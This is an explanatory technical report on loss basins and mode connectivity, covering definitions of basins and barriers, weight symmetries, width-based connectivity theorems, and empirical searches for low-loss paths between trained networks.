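# Loss Basins and Learned Algorithms: Are Networks That Solve a Task Differently Separated in Parameter Space?

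## What a loss basin is, and what counts as a different algorithm

A neural network is a function built by chaining together many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. Training changes the weights to make the network's outputs match the targets in a set of examples, and the training loss measures the remaining error. For example, mean squared error is the average squared difference between output and target, so a loss of zero means a perfect fit.

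Write down all the weights of one network in a fixed order and they become the coordinates of a single point. The space of all such points is the network's parameter space: a plane for two weights, a space of a billion dimensions for a billion weights. Every point has a loss, which one can picture as the height of the ground there. Gradient descent, the basic method of training, starts from a random point and repeats the update

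θ_next = θ − h·∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss climbs most steeply, and h for a small step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples at each step. This is far cheaper, and it also means that two runs from the same starting point take different routes.

Networks in practical use often have more weights than they need to fit their training data, which is called being overparameterised. Many settings of the weights then give low training loss, and some of these solutions may compute their answers in different ways. For example, a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another could work out who did what to whom, or it could just check whether the two sentences use the same words. Both methods would give the same label on most ordinary examples. Do solutions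 that use different algorithms lie in separate low-loss regions of parameter space, with higher loss between them?

*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) traces how experiments from 2018 onwards led researchers to picture solutions in connected low-loss regions, rather than each at the bottom of its own isolated valley. Whether networks that use different algorithms can still be separated in this picture depends on what "connected" and "a different algorithm" mean, and researchers use both terms in several ways.

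### Three meanings of "basin"

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, remark that the literature often uses "basin" loosely, for any area of parameter space with fairly low loss. A network with two weights, f(x) = a·w·x, is enough to show that the word's meanings differ. Suppose there is one training example, with input x = 1 and target output 1. The loss is (1 − aw)², and the solutions are the points where aw = 1. They form a hyperbola with two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Every point on either branch computes the same function, f(x) = x.

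In its oldest sense, a basin is a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training flows to a particular minimum or family of minima. In the two-weight network, the sum a + w never changes sign under gradient flow, the idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Training therefore ends on the positive branch if the sum starts positive and on the negative branch if it starts negative. A start exactly on the dividing line, a + w = 0, converges to a = w = 0, a saddle point where the gradient is zero but the loss is still 1. *Get rich quick* (2024) derives the dividing surface for a model in which w is a vector, and also finds two basins, with starts on the border leading to a saddle point.

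Basins of attraction depend on the training method as well as on the loss. Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024), in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, study networks with one hidden layer and the ReLU activation, max(0, z). For each hidden neuron, gradient flow conserves the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights. In a network with a single output, if a neuron's squared outgoing weight starts out larger than the sum of its squared incoming weights, the outgoing weight can never pass through zero, so it keeps its sign throughout training. Some initialisations therefore prevent gradient flow from reaching the best solution. This restriction need not involve a high-loss barrier, and SGD with ordinary step sizes does not obey the conservation law exactly.

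Some minima have no basin in this sense. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) proves that some very wide networks have regions of local minima where a descent path can end but that do not attract paths starting nearby. SGD has a good chance of escaping these regions because of its noise. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) defines a basin without reference to training dynamics, as a convex region in which the points below any given loss form a connected set and all local minima have the same loss.

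In a second sense, a "basin" is a connected region, meaning a set of low-loss points where any two can be joined by a continuous path, straight or curved, that stays at low loss. Each branch of the hyperbola is a connected region, since one can move along it at zero loss. The two branches are separate regions because any path from positive weights to negative ones must pass through a = 0 or w = 0, where the output is zero and the loss is 1. Mode connectivity is the usual name for the existence of a low-loss path between two solutions.

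The third sense is the linear basin. Two solutions share a linear basin if the loss does not rise meaningfully along the straight line between them, a property called linear mode connectivity. This condition is much stricter than lying in the same connected region. The points (a, w) = (1, 1) and (1/4, 4) are in one connected region because they lie on the same branch of the hyperbola. But halfway along the straight line between them, the product aw is about 1.56 and the loss is about 0.32, so they are in different linear basins.

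Neyshabur and colleagues used straight lines because earlier work had found low-loss curves between any pair of solutions, and a definition that allowed curves would have put every solution in one basin. Their basin is a convex set (one that contains the whole segment between any two of its points) in which most points have nearly the same loss, and the loss is higher just outside it. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) uses a related notion, the ε-convex basin. In such a basin, the loss at any weighted average of points exceeds the same weighted average of their losses by at most ε. This is stricter than requiring low loss on the straight line between each pair, because three networks can have low loss along every side of the triangle they span and still have higher loss in the middle.

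Below, "basin" on its own means a linear basin. Most experiments on trained networks test for linear basins, because checking a straight line takes little compute and doesn't require searching for a path.

### The barrier, and a two-neuron example

The standard measure of separation along a straight line is the loss barrier. For two solutions A and B it is

max over t from 0 to 1 of L((1−t)A + tB) − [(1−t)L(A) + tL(B)]

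The first term is the loss of a network whose weights blend A's and B's in the proportion t. The bracketed term is what the loss would be if it changed linearly between the endpoints. Juneja and colleagues take this form from work by Entezari and colleagues.

Crisostomi subtracts the plain average of the two endpoint losses instead. The two versions agree when A and B have equal loss but can differ otherwise. If the loss climbs evenly from 0 at A to 0.2 at B, the formula above gives a barrier of zero and the averaged version gives 0.1. A reported barrier also depends on the data used to compute L. Juneja and colleagues use held-out examples of the ordinary task, and the same pair of networks may have a different barrier on the training set. Under the formula above, the barrier is zero when the loss along the line never rises above the linear interpolation between the endpoint losses. A very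 small rise hardly separates two networks, so a test for a shared basin also needs a tolerance, such as the ε in the definition of an ε-convex basin.

What does a barrier tell us about algorithms? Take the network

f(x) = a1·max(0, w1·x) + a2·max(0, w2·x)

and require it to output 1 at x = 1 and also at x = −1, under mean squared error. Solution A has w = (1, −1) and a = (1, 1). Its first neuron handles positive inputs, its second handles negative ones, and together they compute |x|. Solution B swaps the two neurons: w = (−1, 1) and a = (1, 1). It also computes |x|.

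On the straight line from A to B, the weights w are (1−2t, 2t−1), and the output at both training inputs is |1−2t|. The loss is therefore (1 − |1−2t|)², which is 0.25 a quarter of the way along. At the midpoint, both weights are zero, so the network outputs 0 and the loss is 1. Since both endpoints have zero loss, the barrier is 1.

A curved path does better but cannot avoid the obstacle. On any path, w1 must go from 1 to −1, so it passes through zero, where the first neuron outputs 0 for every input. The other neuron can respond to positive inputs or negative inputs but not both, so the network outputs 0 at one of the two training points. The squared error there is 1, so the mean is at least 0.5. One path keeps the loss from ever exceeding 0.5. It first shrinks w1 to zero, which leaves the network outputting 0 at x = 1. Then w1 moves from 0 to −1 while w2 moves from −1 to 0, so the first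 neuron gradually replaces the second at x = −1 with no error there. Finally, w2 rises from 0 to 1.

So A and B are separate in both senses, with a straight-line barrier of 1 and no path of any shape below 0.5, and they compute the same function on every input in the same way. A barrier alone does not show a different algorithm. (A third neuron would give the network room to make the exchange at zero loss, which is the germ of the theorems that connect all the solutions of sufficiently wide networks.)

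The reverse inference, from a shared basin to a shared algorithm, also fails. If the training example at x = −1 is dropped, leaving only the one at x = 1, then with w fixed at (1, −1) and a1 = 1, the value of a2 no longer affects the loss. The network computes |x| at a2 = 1 and x at a2 = −1. A straight line of zero loss joins these two networks, but only the second network's output depends on the sign of its input. Gradient descent would not favour either network, because the example at x = 1 never activates the second neuron and a2 stays at its random initial value.

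Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes the corresponding point about full-sized networks. He stresses that the points along the low-loss curves between trained networks represent different functions, which make different predictions on test inputs. He thinks "local optima" is a misnomer for such solutions.

### Symmetries of the weights

The swap that turned A into B is an example of a permutation symmetry. The order of the neurons within a hidden layer is arbitrary, because the next layer receives the same sum after any reordering in which each neuron keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings. As Crisostomi notes, the counts multiply across layers, so a network with two such layers has about 13 trillion orderings, and it computes the same function under all of them.

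Rescaling is the other common symmetry. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's output unchanged, because max(0, αz) = α·max(0, z). Rescaling needs an activation that scales in proportion to its input, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out, so it fails for smooth saturating activations such as the sigmoid or tanh. Permutation works with any activation, as long as all neurons in the layer share it.

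Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in their survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, that a continuous symmetry such as rescaling stretches one minimum into a connected set of equally good points, whereas a discrete symmetry such as permutation makes copies of the minimum elsewhere. The network with two neurons and two training examples shows both effects. Rescaling spreads A over a surface of solutions with w1 > 0 and w2 < 0, swapping the neurons produces a second surface with the signs reversed, and there are no other solutions. Rescaling alone can also produce a barrier, as it did on the hyperbola, because the straight line between two points on the same surface can leave that surface if they are far enough apart.

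The natural remedy is permutation alignment, which reorders one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible before the line is drawn. In the example, this turns B into A and the barrier disappears. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a similar result about curved paths for networks with purely linear neurons and invertible weight matrices. The zero-loss solutions of these networks can form disconnected pieces, but reordering the neurons is enough to connect any two solutions once the hidden layers have at least two neurons.

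For more than two networks, *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes weak and strong versions of the claim by how much freedom the alignment gets. In the weak version, the reordering may depend on which two networks are being compared. Matching every pair in this way does not guarantee that one fixed reordering per network would bring them all into a single basin.

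Alignment cannot always settle the matter, because permutation and rescaling may not account for all the weights that produce the same function. Zhao and colleagues report that, under known conditions, the function of a tanh network determines its weights up to permutations and sign flips. ReLU networks can have additional, hidden symmetries. In the simplest case, a neuron outputs zero on every input, and some changes to its weights leave the function the same even though no rescaling or permutation would produce them.

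*Git Re-Basin* (2022) reports that its three alignment methods succeed with large image-recognition networks but fail with thin ones, and conjectures that permutation is only part of the explanation. A barrier that remains after alignment may come from a difference in algorithm, a poor match between neurons, or a symmetry that the alignment left out.

### Three standards for "a different algorithm"

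The most practical standard is behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Two rules that agree on ordinary examples will disagree on some other inputs, and a good test includes those. Juneja and colleagues use HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect shortcuts in networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A network that relies on shared words will judge that "The cat scared the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", while one that tracks who did what will not.

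Such tests are easy to run and need no access to the inside of a network, but they can only distinguish rules that give different answers on the chosen inputs. HANS, for example, targets several shortcuts, including accepting any second sentence built from words in the first and accepting any that forms a grammatical unit of the first. Given "If the actor slept, the judge left", a network using either shortcut wrongly accepts "The actor slept", so this kind of item can't show which one it uses. A difference in test scores also doesn't always mean a different rule, since two networks might use the same rule with slightly different thresholds.

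The next standard compares networks by which input features they rely on. To test this, researchers change one feature, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the output changes. Suppose that in a set of training pictures every class of object has its own background colour. A network could fit the data by shape or by colour, and repainting the backgrounds would show which it uses. Unlike a test score, this identifies what in the input drives the answer, and researchers have based a formal definition of mechanistic similarity on the idea. But it does not examine the computation inside the network, and two networks that both rely on shape may still process it quite differently.

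The most demanding standard compares internal computation, the intermediate steps between input and output. It can separate networks that agree on every possible input. Give the |x| network a third neuron and set w = (1, −1, −1). With a = (1, 1, 0) it adds the positive part of x to the negative part. With a = (1, −1, 2) it first reconstructs x itself, as the positive part minus the negative part, and then adds the negative part twice. Are those two algorithms, or one algorithm with a redundant step? Both answers are defensible, and the standard gives no verdict until someone fixes how fine a difference should count. (The straight line between these two settings has zero loss throughout.)

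Full internal comparison requires reverse-engineering, which researchers have done mainly on small networks. For larger ones, they often use similarity scores instead. Neyshabur and colleagues trained image networks on chest X-rays and compared their layers using centred kernel alignment, a score that is high when two networks represent the same inputs in similar ways, regardless of neuron order. Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights scored between 0.16 and 0.82, depending on the layer, and had no performance barrier between them. Two networks trained from random weights never scored above 0.05 and had a clear barrier between them.

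This is suggestive, since reordering alone cannot explain the low scores. But such scores measure how similar intermediate results are and do not identify the steps that produced them. Pretraining also changed both the starting point and the features, so the comparison does not show that one caused the other.

In this report, a network's mechanism means how it computes its answers, judged either by the input features it relies on or by its internal computation.

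### The questions that result

Combining the two senses of connection with the three standards for a different algorithm gives six questions, which can have different answers. The networks that compute |x| and x show that, in all six cases, different algorithms are not always separated. The two networks differ in their behaviour away from the training data, in whether they use the sign of the input, and in their internal arithmetic, yet a straight line of zero loss joins them. It is still an open question whether the networks that training produces are separated when their algorithms differ.

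| Standard for a different algorithm | Paths of any shape | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution behaviour | Can a low-loss curve join two trained networks that give different answers on unfamiliar inputs? | Does a barrier between two trained networks predict that they will disagree on such inputs? |
| Input features | Can a low-loss curve lead from a network that relies on one cue to a network that relies on another? | Does a barrier remain between two such networks after permutation alignment? |
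| Internal computation | Do networks with different internal computations ever occupy separate connected regions? | Do networks in the same linear basin share their internal computation? |

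## When theory says all solutions form one connected region

In the |x| network with two neurons, no path of zero loss joins solutions A and B, because neither neuron's incoming weight can change sign without spoiling the fit. If we add a third neuron with an output weight of zero, the network still computes |x|, and the new neuron's incoming weight w3 can take any value without changing the loss.

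Two kinds of move then lead from A to B. If a neuron's output weight is zero, its incoming weight can change freely. If two neurons have the same incoming weight, output weight can pass from one to the other, because (1−t)·max(0, wx) + t·max(0, wx) equals max(0, wx) for every t. The table gives the weights after each move.

| Move | w1, w2, w3 | a1, a2, a3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start at A with an idle third neuron | 1, −1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
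| Make the third neuron a copy of the first | 1, −1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Shift the first neuron's output weight to the third | 1, −1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Turn the first neuron around | −1, −1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Shift the second neuron's output weight to the first | −1, −1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Turn the second neuron around | −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Shift the third neuron's output weight to the second | −1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
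| Return the third neuron to its starting point, arriving at B | −1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

The network computes |x| at every point on this path, so the loss is zero throughout.

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, prove a general version. They call a network minimal if removing any neuron would prevent it from reaching zero loss, and they assume that its zero-loss solution is unique up to reordering of the neurons. The solutions are then isolated points, one for each ordering. Adding one neuron to each hidden layer joins all these points into a single connected set.

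For networks with one hidden layer, Şimşek and colleagues also count the flat pieces that make up this set. When a minimal network of two neurons gains a third, there are 12 pieces. In six of them the extra neuron has zero output weight, and in the other six it has the same incoming weights as another neuron. The path in the table would pass through seven of the 12, including some of each kind. The theorem assumes a smooth activation. It excludes ReLU because rescaling the weights of ReLU neurons adds further solutions.

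Every point in the joined set computes the same function. The theorem is therefore about reordered copies of one solution, and it doesn't show whether a path exists between networks that give different answers on unfamiliar inputs.

### Changing the mechanism along the path

Take again the training pictures in which each class of object has its own background colour, and suppose that a network classifies them by shape using only half of its hidden neurons. The other half has zero output weights, so its incoming weights can change freely until it forms a complete colour classifier. The network can then reduce the output weights of the shape half while it increases those of the colour half. Its output becomes

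f(x) = (1−t)·S(x) + t·C(x)

where S and C are the outputs of the shape classifier and the colour classifier. Both fit the training labels, so every mixture of them does too. More generally, if the loss is convex in the network's output, as squared error and cross-entropy are, the loss along this stretch never exceeds the higher of its two end values.

The network relies only on shape at t = 0 and only on colour at t = 1. In between, it contains both classifiers, and only their shares change. A low-loss path can therefore join two mechanisms that have nothing in common. Lubana and colleagues (2023) have applied theorems of this kind to networks that rely on different cues.

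Some trained networks can do without half of their neurons, even though half are seldom idle. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) builds a theorem on this. It calls a solution ε-dropout-stable if, starting from any hidden layer, one can set at least half of the neurons in that layer and every later hidden layer to zero, and rescale the outputs of the rest by some factor, without raising the loss by more than ε. For a fully connected ReLU network and a convex loss, any two ε-dropout-stable solutions are connected by a path on which the loss never exceeds the higher endpoint's loss by more than ε. The path consists of straight segments, and their number grows in proportion to the network's depth.

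Kuditipudi and colleagues also prove a version for noise-stable solutions, in which small random disturbances to one layer have little effect on the later ones. This stronger assumption reduces the path to ten segments.

These conditions concern the solutions themselves and don't depend on the number of training examples, which makes them the most realistic in this literature. They also don't require training with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Kuditipudi and colleagues trained small image networks without dropout on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tried 20 random subsets of the filters (the counterpart of neurons in such networks) in each trial. The best subset usually kept the loss fairly low, especially when it could include more than half of the filters. *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*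 (2019) adds that SGD solutions become more dropout-stable as networks get wider, so the guaranteed upper limit on the barrier shrinks towards zero.

### How much width guarantees a path

If the network is wide enough, no condition on the solutions is needed. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proves that all solutions form one connected region for fully connected networks with a convex loss and N distinct training examples. The proof requires the first hidden layer to have at least 2N neurons and, from the second hidden layer onwards, each layer to be narrower than the one before. The activation must be strictly monotonic, take every real value, and not be a straight line. Leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs where ReLU is flat, meets these conditions.

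The conclusion is that, for any loss level, the set of all weights with loss at or below that level is connected. For example, if two networks both have a loss of at most 0.01, they are joined by a path along which the loss never exceeds 0.01.

Plain ReLU is not strictly monotonic because it is flat for negative inputs, and Nguyen's version of the theorem for ReLU requires at least 2N neurons in every hidden layer. For leaky ReLU, *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) reduces the requirement on the first hidden layer from 2N to N + 1. "Two hidden neurons per training example in one layer" therefore accurately summarizes the 2019 theorem for leaky ReLU, but it is about twice what the later proof requires, and it is not enough for plain ReLU networks with several hidden layers.

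The proof uses N + 1 neurons because that guarantees at least one is redundant on the training data. Each hidden neuron's outputs on the N training examples form a list of N numbers, and among N + 1 such lists, at least one is a weighted sum of the others. The next layer can therefore obtain that neuron's contribution from the other neurons, and the neuron's outgoing weights can shrink to zero without changing any output on the training data. The neuron is now spare, like the third neuron in the |x| network, and can take on incoming weights from the other solution. Repeating this makes the first layers of the two networks identical, and Nguyen then uses the convexity of the loss to connect the layers above.

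This neuron is redundant only on the training examples. On other inputs, its output may not equal the same weighted sum, so the network's answers there can change while its training loss stays the same. This is how the theorem covers networks with different mechanisms, although its assumptions concern only the architecture, the loss and the data. When those assumptions hold, all solutions lie in one connected region, however differently they compute their answers.

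Practical networks are much narrower than this. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the first hidden layer would need 60,001 neurons. A first layer of 1,000 neurons, with each image's 784 pixels as input, has 784,000 weights. That is far more than the number of images, but the layer is still sixty times too narrow. Nguyen also notes that the 2019 results don't directly apply to the convolutional image networks in which experimenters had found low-loss paths. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are not plain fully connected networks either.

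### Guarantees that allow a small rise in loss

Freeman and Bruna (2016) earlier proved a result that does not depend on the number of training examples, in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* ("half-rectified" refers to ReLU). Their network has one hidden layer of m neurons and a single output. The loss is squared error averaged over the whole data distribution, plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the output weights. They also limit the length of each neuron's incoming weight vector.

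When a network has enough neurons, some have incoming weights that point in nearly the same direction. Merging these near-duplicates raises the loss only slightly and frees neurons, which can then form a smaller reference network. Each of the two solutions can reach it by shifting its output weights, so a path through the reference network joins them. The loss may rise along this path, but the increase shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/n), up to a constant, where m is the number of neurons and n is the number of inputs.

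This guarantee is weak when there are many inputs. With n inputs, halving the permitted rise in loss takes 2^n times as many neurons. That is 1,024 times as many for ten inputs, and an impossible number for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. But the formula gives only an upper limit, so the lowest barrier between two real networks may be much smaller.

The preprint *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026) extends the argument to convex losses with a bounded slope, such as cross-entropy, under similar limits on the weights. For networks with m neurons and n ≥ 2 inputs that are below a fixed loss level, the worst rise above that level along a connecting path shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/(n−1)). For networks close to the best achievable loss, the guaranteed rate is m^(−1/(n+1)). With a single input, four neurons are enough for a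 path with no rise.

The dependence on the number of inputs is about as severe as before. With ten inputs, halving the bound takes 512 times as many neurons at a fixed loss level and 2,048 times as many near the optimum. In Baturin's experiments, the connections were much better than the bound might suggest. Across 720 pairs of networks with at least 16 neurons, the best path found for each pair never raised the loss by more than 0.0000166. These were small networks with one hidden layer, trained on artificial data, so the result may not carry over to deep networks.

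### Narrow networks with disconnected solutions

Below the required widths, solutions can form separate regions. Freeman and Bruna give an example much like the |x| network, in which two ReLU neurons handle inputs from two clusters. Swapping the neurons gives an equally good solution, but every path between the two solutions passes through a network with an error of at least 1/2. They argue that one can construct such data for any ReLU architecture by using the network's own outputs as targets.

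Nguyen proved in a 2021 note that a network with one hidden layer of N or fewer neurons can also have disconnected solutions. For as many training examples as there are hidden neurons, the neurons' outputs form a square matrix. If the targets for these examples are linearly independent, the network can fit them only when the matrix has a non-zero determinant. Swapping two neurons reverses the determinant's sign, so on any continuous path between the original and swapped networks, the determinant must reach zero at some point, where the network cannot fit the examples. Linearly independent targets require at least as many outputs as hidden neurons, so this argument does not apply to a network with a wide hidden layer and a single output.

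Determinants also explain the disconnected pieces in the linear networks of *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*. When a network has l layers and every weight matrix is square and invertible, the choice of any l − 1 matrices determines the last one. Each of those l − 1 matrices has either a positive or a negative determinant, which gives 2^(l−1) separate pieces however wide the layers are. For two layers with one neuron each, these are the two branches of the hyperbola aw = 1. Freeman and Bruna prove that linear networks have connected solutions when every hidden layer is wider than the narrower of the input and output, but networks with square matrices don't meet this condition because all their layers have the same width.

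The number of pieces also depends on the architecture. Suppose a network has three linear layers with one weight each and a single training example with input and target 1. Its solutions satisfy w1·w2·w3 = 1, so w1 and w2 can take any nonzero values, and together they determine w3. The two axes divide the plane of w1 and w2 into four regions, so the solutions form four pieces. A skip connection that adds the original input to the second layer's output changes the condition to w3·(w1·w2 + 1) = 1. This excludes only the hyperbola w1·w2 = −1, which divides the plane into three regions, so the solutions form three pieces.

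All these examples separate networks that compute the same function, so they are not evidence that different algorithms are separated in parameter space. Kuditipudi and colleagues construct an example that does provide such evidence. For any width h, they design a training set with h + 2 input features that a ReLU network with h hidden neurons can fit in two ways. One solution applies ReLU to each of the first two features and subtracts the second result from the first, using two active neurons. The other ignores those two features and adds up the remaining h, using one neuron for each.

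The subtraction requires a negative output weight, but the sum's output weights are all positive. Any path between the two solutions must therefore pass through a network with one output weight at zero and the other h − 1 positive, and Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that no such network fits the data. Reordering the neurons would not help, because it does not change the sign of any output weight.

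So solutions that rely on entirely different inputs can lie in separate connected regions, even in a network with many more neurons than the two it needs. This doesn't contradict Nguyen's theorem, because the training set has more than three times as many examples as the network has neurons. But the data are highly artificial, and the summing solution uses every neuron. The proof also doesn't show that training would find both solutions.

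### What a guaranteed path leaves open

A low-loss path between two networks may be far from straight. Kuditipudi and colleagues trained two networks of a standard image-recognition design, VGG-11, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. A path of up to 13 segments between the networks kept the training loss fairly low. On the straight line between them, the loss rose as high as 2.34 and accuracy fell as low as 10%, the level of random guessing. The two networks were in different linear basins, even though a low-loss path connected them.

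Paths can also be long. Freeman and Bruna searched for low-loss paths between trained networks and divided the length of each path by the straight-line distance between its ends. The ratio was close to 1 when they allowed a high loss, but once they required the loss to fall below a certain level, it grew as the networks fitted the data better.

There is also little reason to expect training to follow such a path. If a network fits every example exactly under squared error, the gradient is zero for every batch, so gradient descent and SGD both stop, even if a path of zero loss continues from that point. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, could make the network drift, though not towards any particular solution.

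Training can fail to reach a solution even when all solutions are connected. Nguyen points out that gradient descent can still fail because of saddle points or a bad starting point. Şimşek and colleagues trained networks with five hidden neurons on data from a minimal network with four. By their theorem, the one extra neuron is enough to connect all the solutions that differ only in the order of their neurons. Still, only a fraction of 50 random initialisations led to zero loss, whereas networks with 45 neurons reached it consistently.

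Training can also run alongside the lines used in these proofs without crossing to another solution. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) studies the lines formed by duplicating a neuron and dividing its output weight between the two copies, as in the third-neuron construction. In small regression networks, training often ended in a nearly flat channel parallel to such a line. Along the channel, the incoming weights of two neurons became more and more alike while their output weights grew without limit in opposite directions.

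## Searches for curved low-loss paths between trained networks

The theorems require more width than most practical networks have, so researchers also look for low-loss paths directly. They hold two trained networks, A and B, fixed and place a third setting of the weights, C, between them. The path runs straight from A to C and then straight from C to B. C usually starts at the midpoint of A and B, where the loss may be high. The researchers then repeatedly pick a random point on the path, compute the loss there on a batch of training examples, and adjust C to lower it. Finally, they measure the loss at many points along the path and report the highest value.

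When the solutions form the hyperbola aw = 1, the straight path between (1, 1) and (1/4, 4) reaches a loss of 0.32. A single bend at (1/2, 2) lowers this maximum to 0.016, and more bends can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. But no number of bends can produce a low-loss path between the hyperbola's two branches.

A successful search shows that two networks lie in one connected region where the loss is no higher than the highest loss measured on the path, assuming the loss doesn't jump between the measured points. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the networks are separated, since the path may have had too few bends or the optimiser may have got stuck.

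### The first searches, and a dispute about them

Two papers from 2018 introduced the method. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues) trained simple curves, either chains of straight segments or smooth Bézier curves shaped by a movable control point, on several families of image-recognition networks, including VGG and ResNet. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues) used the AutoNEB algorithm on plain convolutional networks, ResNets and DenseNets.

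AutoNEB places several movable points, called pivots, along the straight line between two networks. The pivots behave as if connected by springs, and each one moves downhill only at right angles to the path (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025, *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*). This stops them from all sliding into the two endpoints. Wherever the loss between two neighbouring pivots is still above a threshold, the algorithm inserts another pivot and continues.

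The Garipov and AutoNEB papers both reported paths with very low loss on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) lists the highest training loss along the path as 0.022 for a Garipov curve between two 158-layer ResNets and 0.0324 for an AutoNEB path between two 20-layer ResNets. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on this task, so these paths are close to flat.

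Tian and colleagues doubt that these results apply to networks trained independently. In one of Garipov's experiments, on the ImageNet image dataset, both networks had been fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. Neyshabur and colleagues found that such networks can lack a performance barrier even on the straight line between them, so a low-loss curve between them is little evidence that one exists between networks trained from scratch.

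Their other objection concerns Garipov's published training script, which sets the random seed to 1 unless the user changes it. Anyone who runs the script twice as documented gets two networks with the same initial weights. Tian and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks this way and compared their weights layer by layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was between 0.45 and 0.98. Between the first network and a third trained with a different seed, it was below 0.08 in every layer. When they searched for a curve between the first and third networks, the training loss on it rose above 1.15.

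This shows what the script does by default, not which seeds Garipov and colleagues used in 2018. The failed search was also a single attempt on one pair of networks. Still, it is a good reason not to rely on that paper alone as evidence that solutions are connected.

The evidence on AutoNEB is mixed. Tian and colleagues ran the original code four times on 20-layer ResNets and got worst losses of 0.52, 0.54, 1.54 and 1.65, far above the published 0.0324. But Di Carlo and colleagues used AutoNEB to connect networks that started from different random weights and found no loss barrier. The loss along their paths was often lower than at the endpoints. They used a 16-layer ResNet with four times the usual width, which may have made the paths easier to find, as the theorems would suggest. They also set up the search differently, so width may not be the explanation.

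### Moving one layer at a time

Tian and colleagues propose a different kind of search. It starts at network A and walks towards B, repairing the network after every step. Each step has three parts:

1. Move some of the layers a small part of the way towards B's weights.
2. Rescale each moved layer so that its weights have the same variance as before.
3. Train the network briefly until its loss is low again, then rescale once more.

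The rescaling is necessary because averaging shrinks weights. If two unrelated sets of weights each have mean zero and variance v, their average has variance v/2, and a network with weights this small is hard to train. Weights with mean zero and a fixed variance lie on a sphere around the origin. The rescaling keeps the path on that sphere, whereas a straight line would pass through its interior.

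The order in which the search moves the layers matters most. For complex networks, it starts with the layers nearest the input and adds later ones in stages. When Tian and colleagues moved all the layers of an 18-layer ResNet at once, the search ran into a barrier and stopped. The loss rose to about 0.2 without the rescaling and above 4 without the retraining.

With all three parts, the training loss stayed at about 0.04 for this ResNet and below 0.1 for the two other main test cases, a network called DLA and a small transformer for images. Tian and colleagues repeated each experiment on at least ten pairs of networks with different seeds, without aligning their neurons, and the results hardly varied. With more computation and careful tuning, they brought the worst loss for one pair of ResNets below 0.006. They also report paths for several newer designs, including MobileNet and EfficientNet.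 Their method produces a list of separate networks, so they checked in several cases that the loss stays low on the short straight lines between consecutive networks.

A variant of the method can connect networks trained with different settings. Stronger weight decay leaves a network with smaller weights, which puts it on a smaller sphere. The search first shrinks A's weights until they reach B's sphere, retraining along the way, and then moves along that sphere to B.

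These results are more consistent than AutoNEB's, but the comparison is not quite fair. Tian and colleagues compared AutoNEB's results on the 20-layer ResNet with their own on the 18-layer one, which has about forty times as many weights despite having fewer layers. A better test used three of the small transformers. AutoNEB connected the first to the second but not to the third. The layer-wise search connected the first to the third, with a worst loss just under 0.3.

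So one method's failure didn't mean that the networks were disconnected. But a loss of 0.3 is well above the level in the main experiments, and whether a path with that loss counts as a connection depends on the chosen threshold.

Tian and colleagues conjecture that all solutions found by SGD lie in one connected region, whatever the seed or training settings. They add that no existing theory supports this for the networks they studied. Their experiments cover image classifiers on small datasets, and connecting some pairs of solutions doesn't prove that all solutions are connected. Still, the conjecture has held in every test so far, including one on solutions where the loss rises unusually steeply on all sides.

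Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, trained two networks from different seeds for each of two further models, and report a low-loss path between the networks in each pair. The first model, DDPM, generates pictures by removing noise step by step and was trained on photographs of flowers. The second, NanoCLIP, learns to match pictures with their captions.

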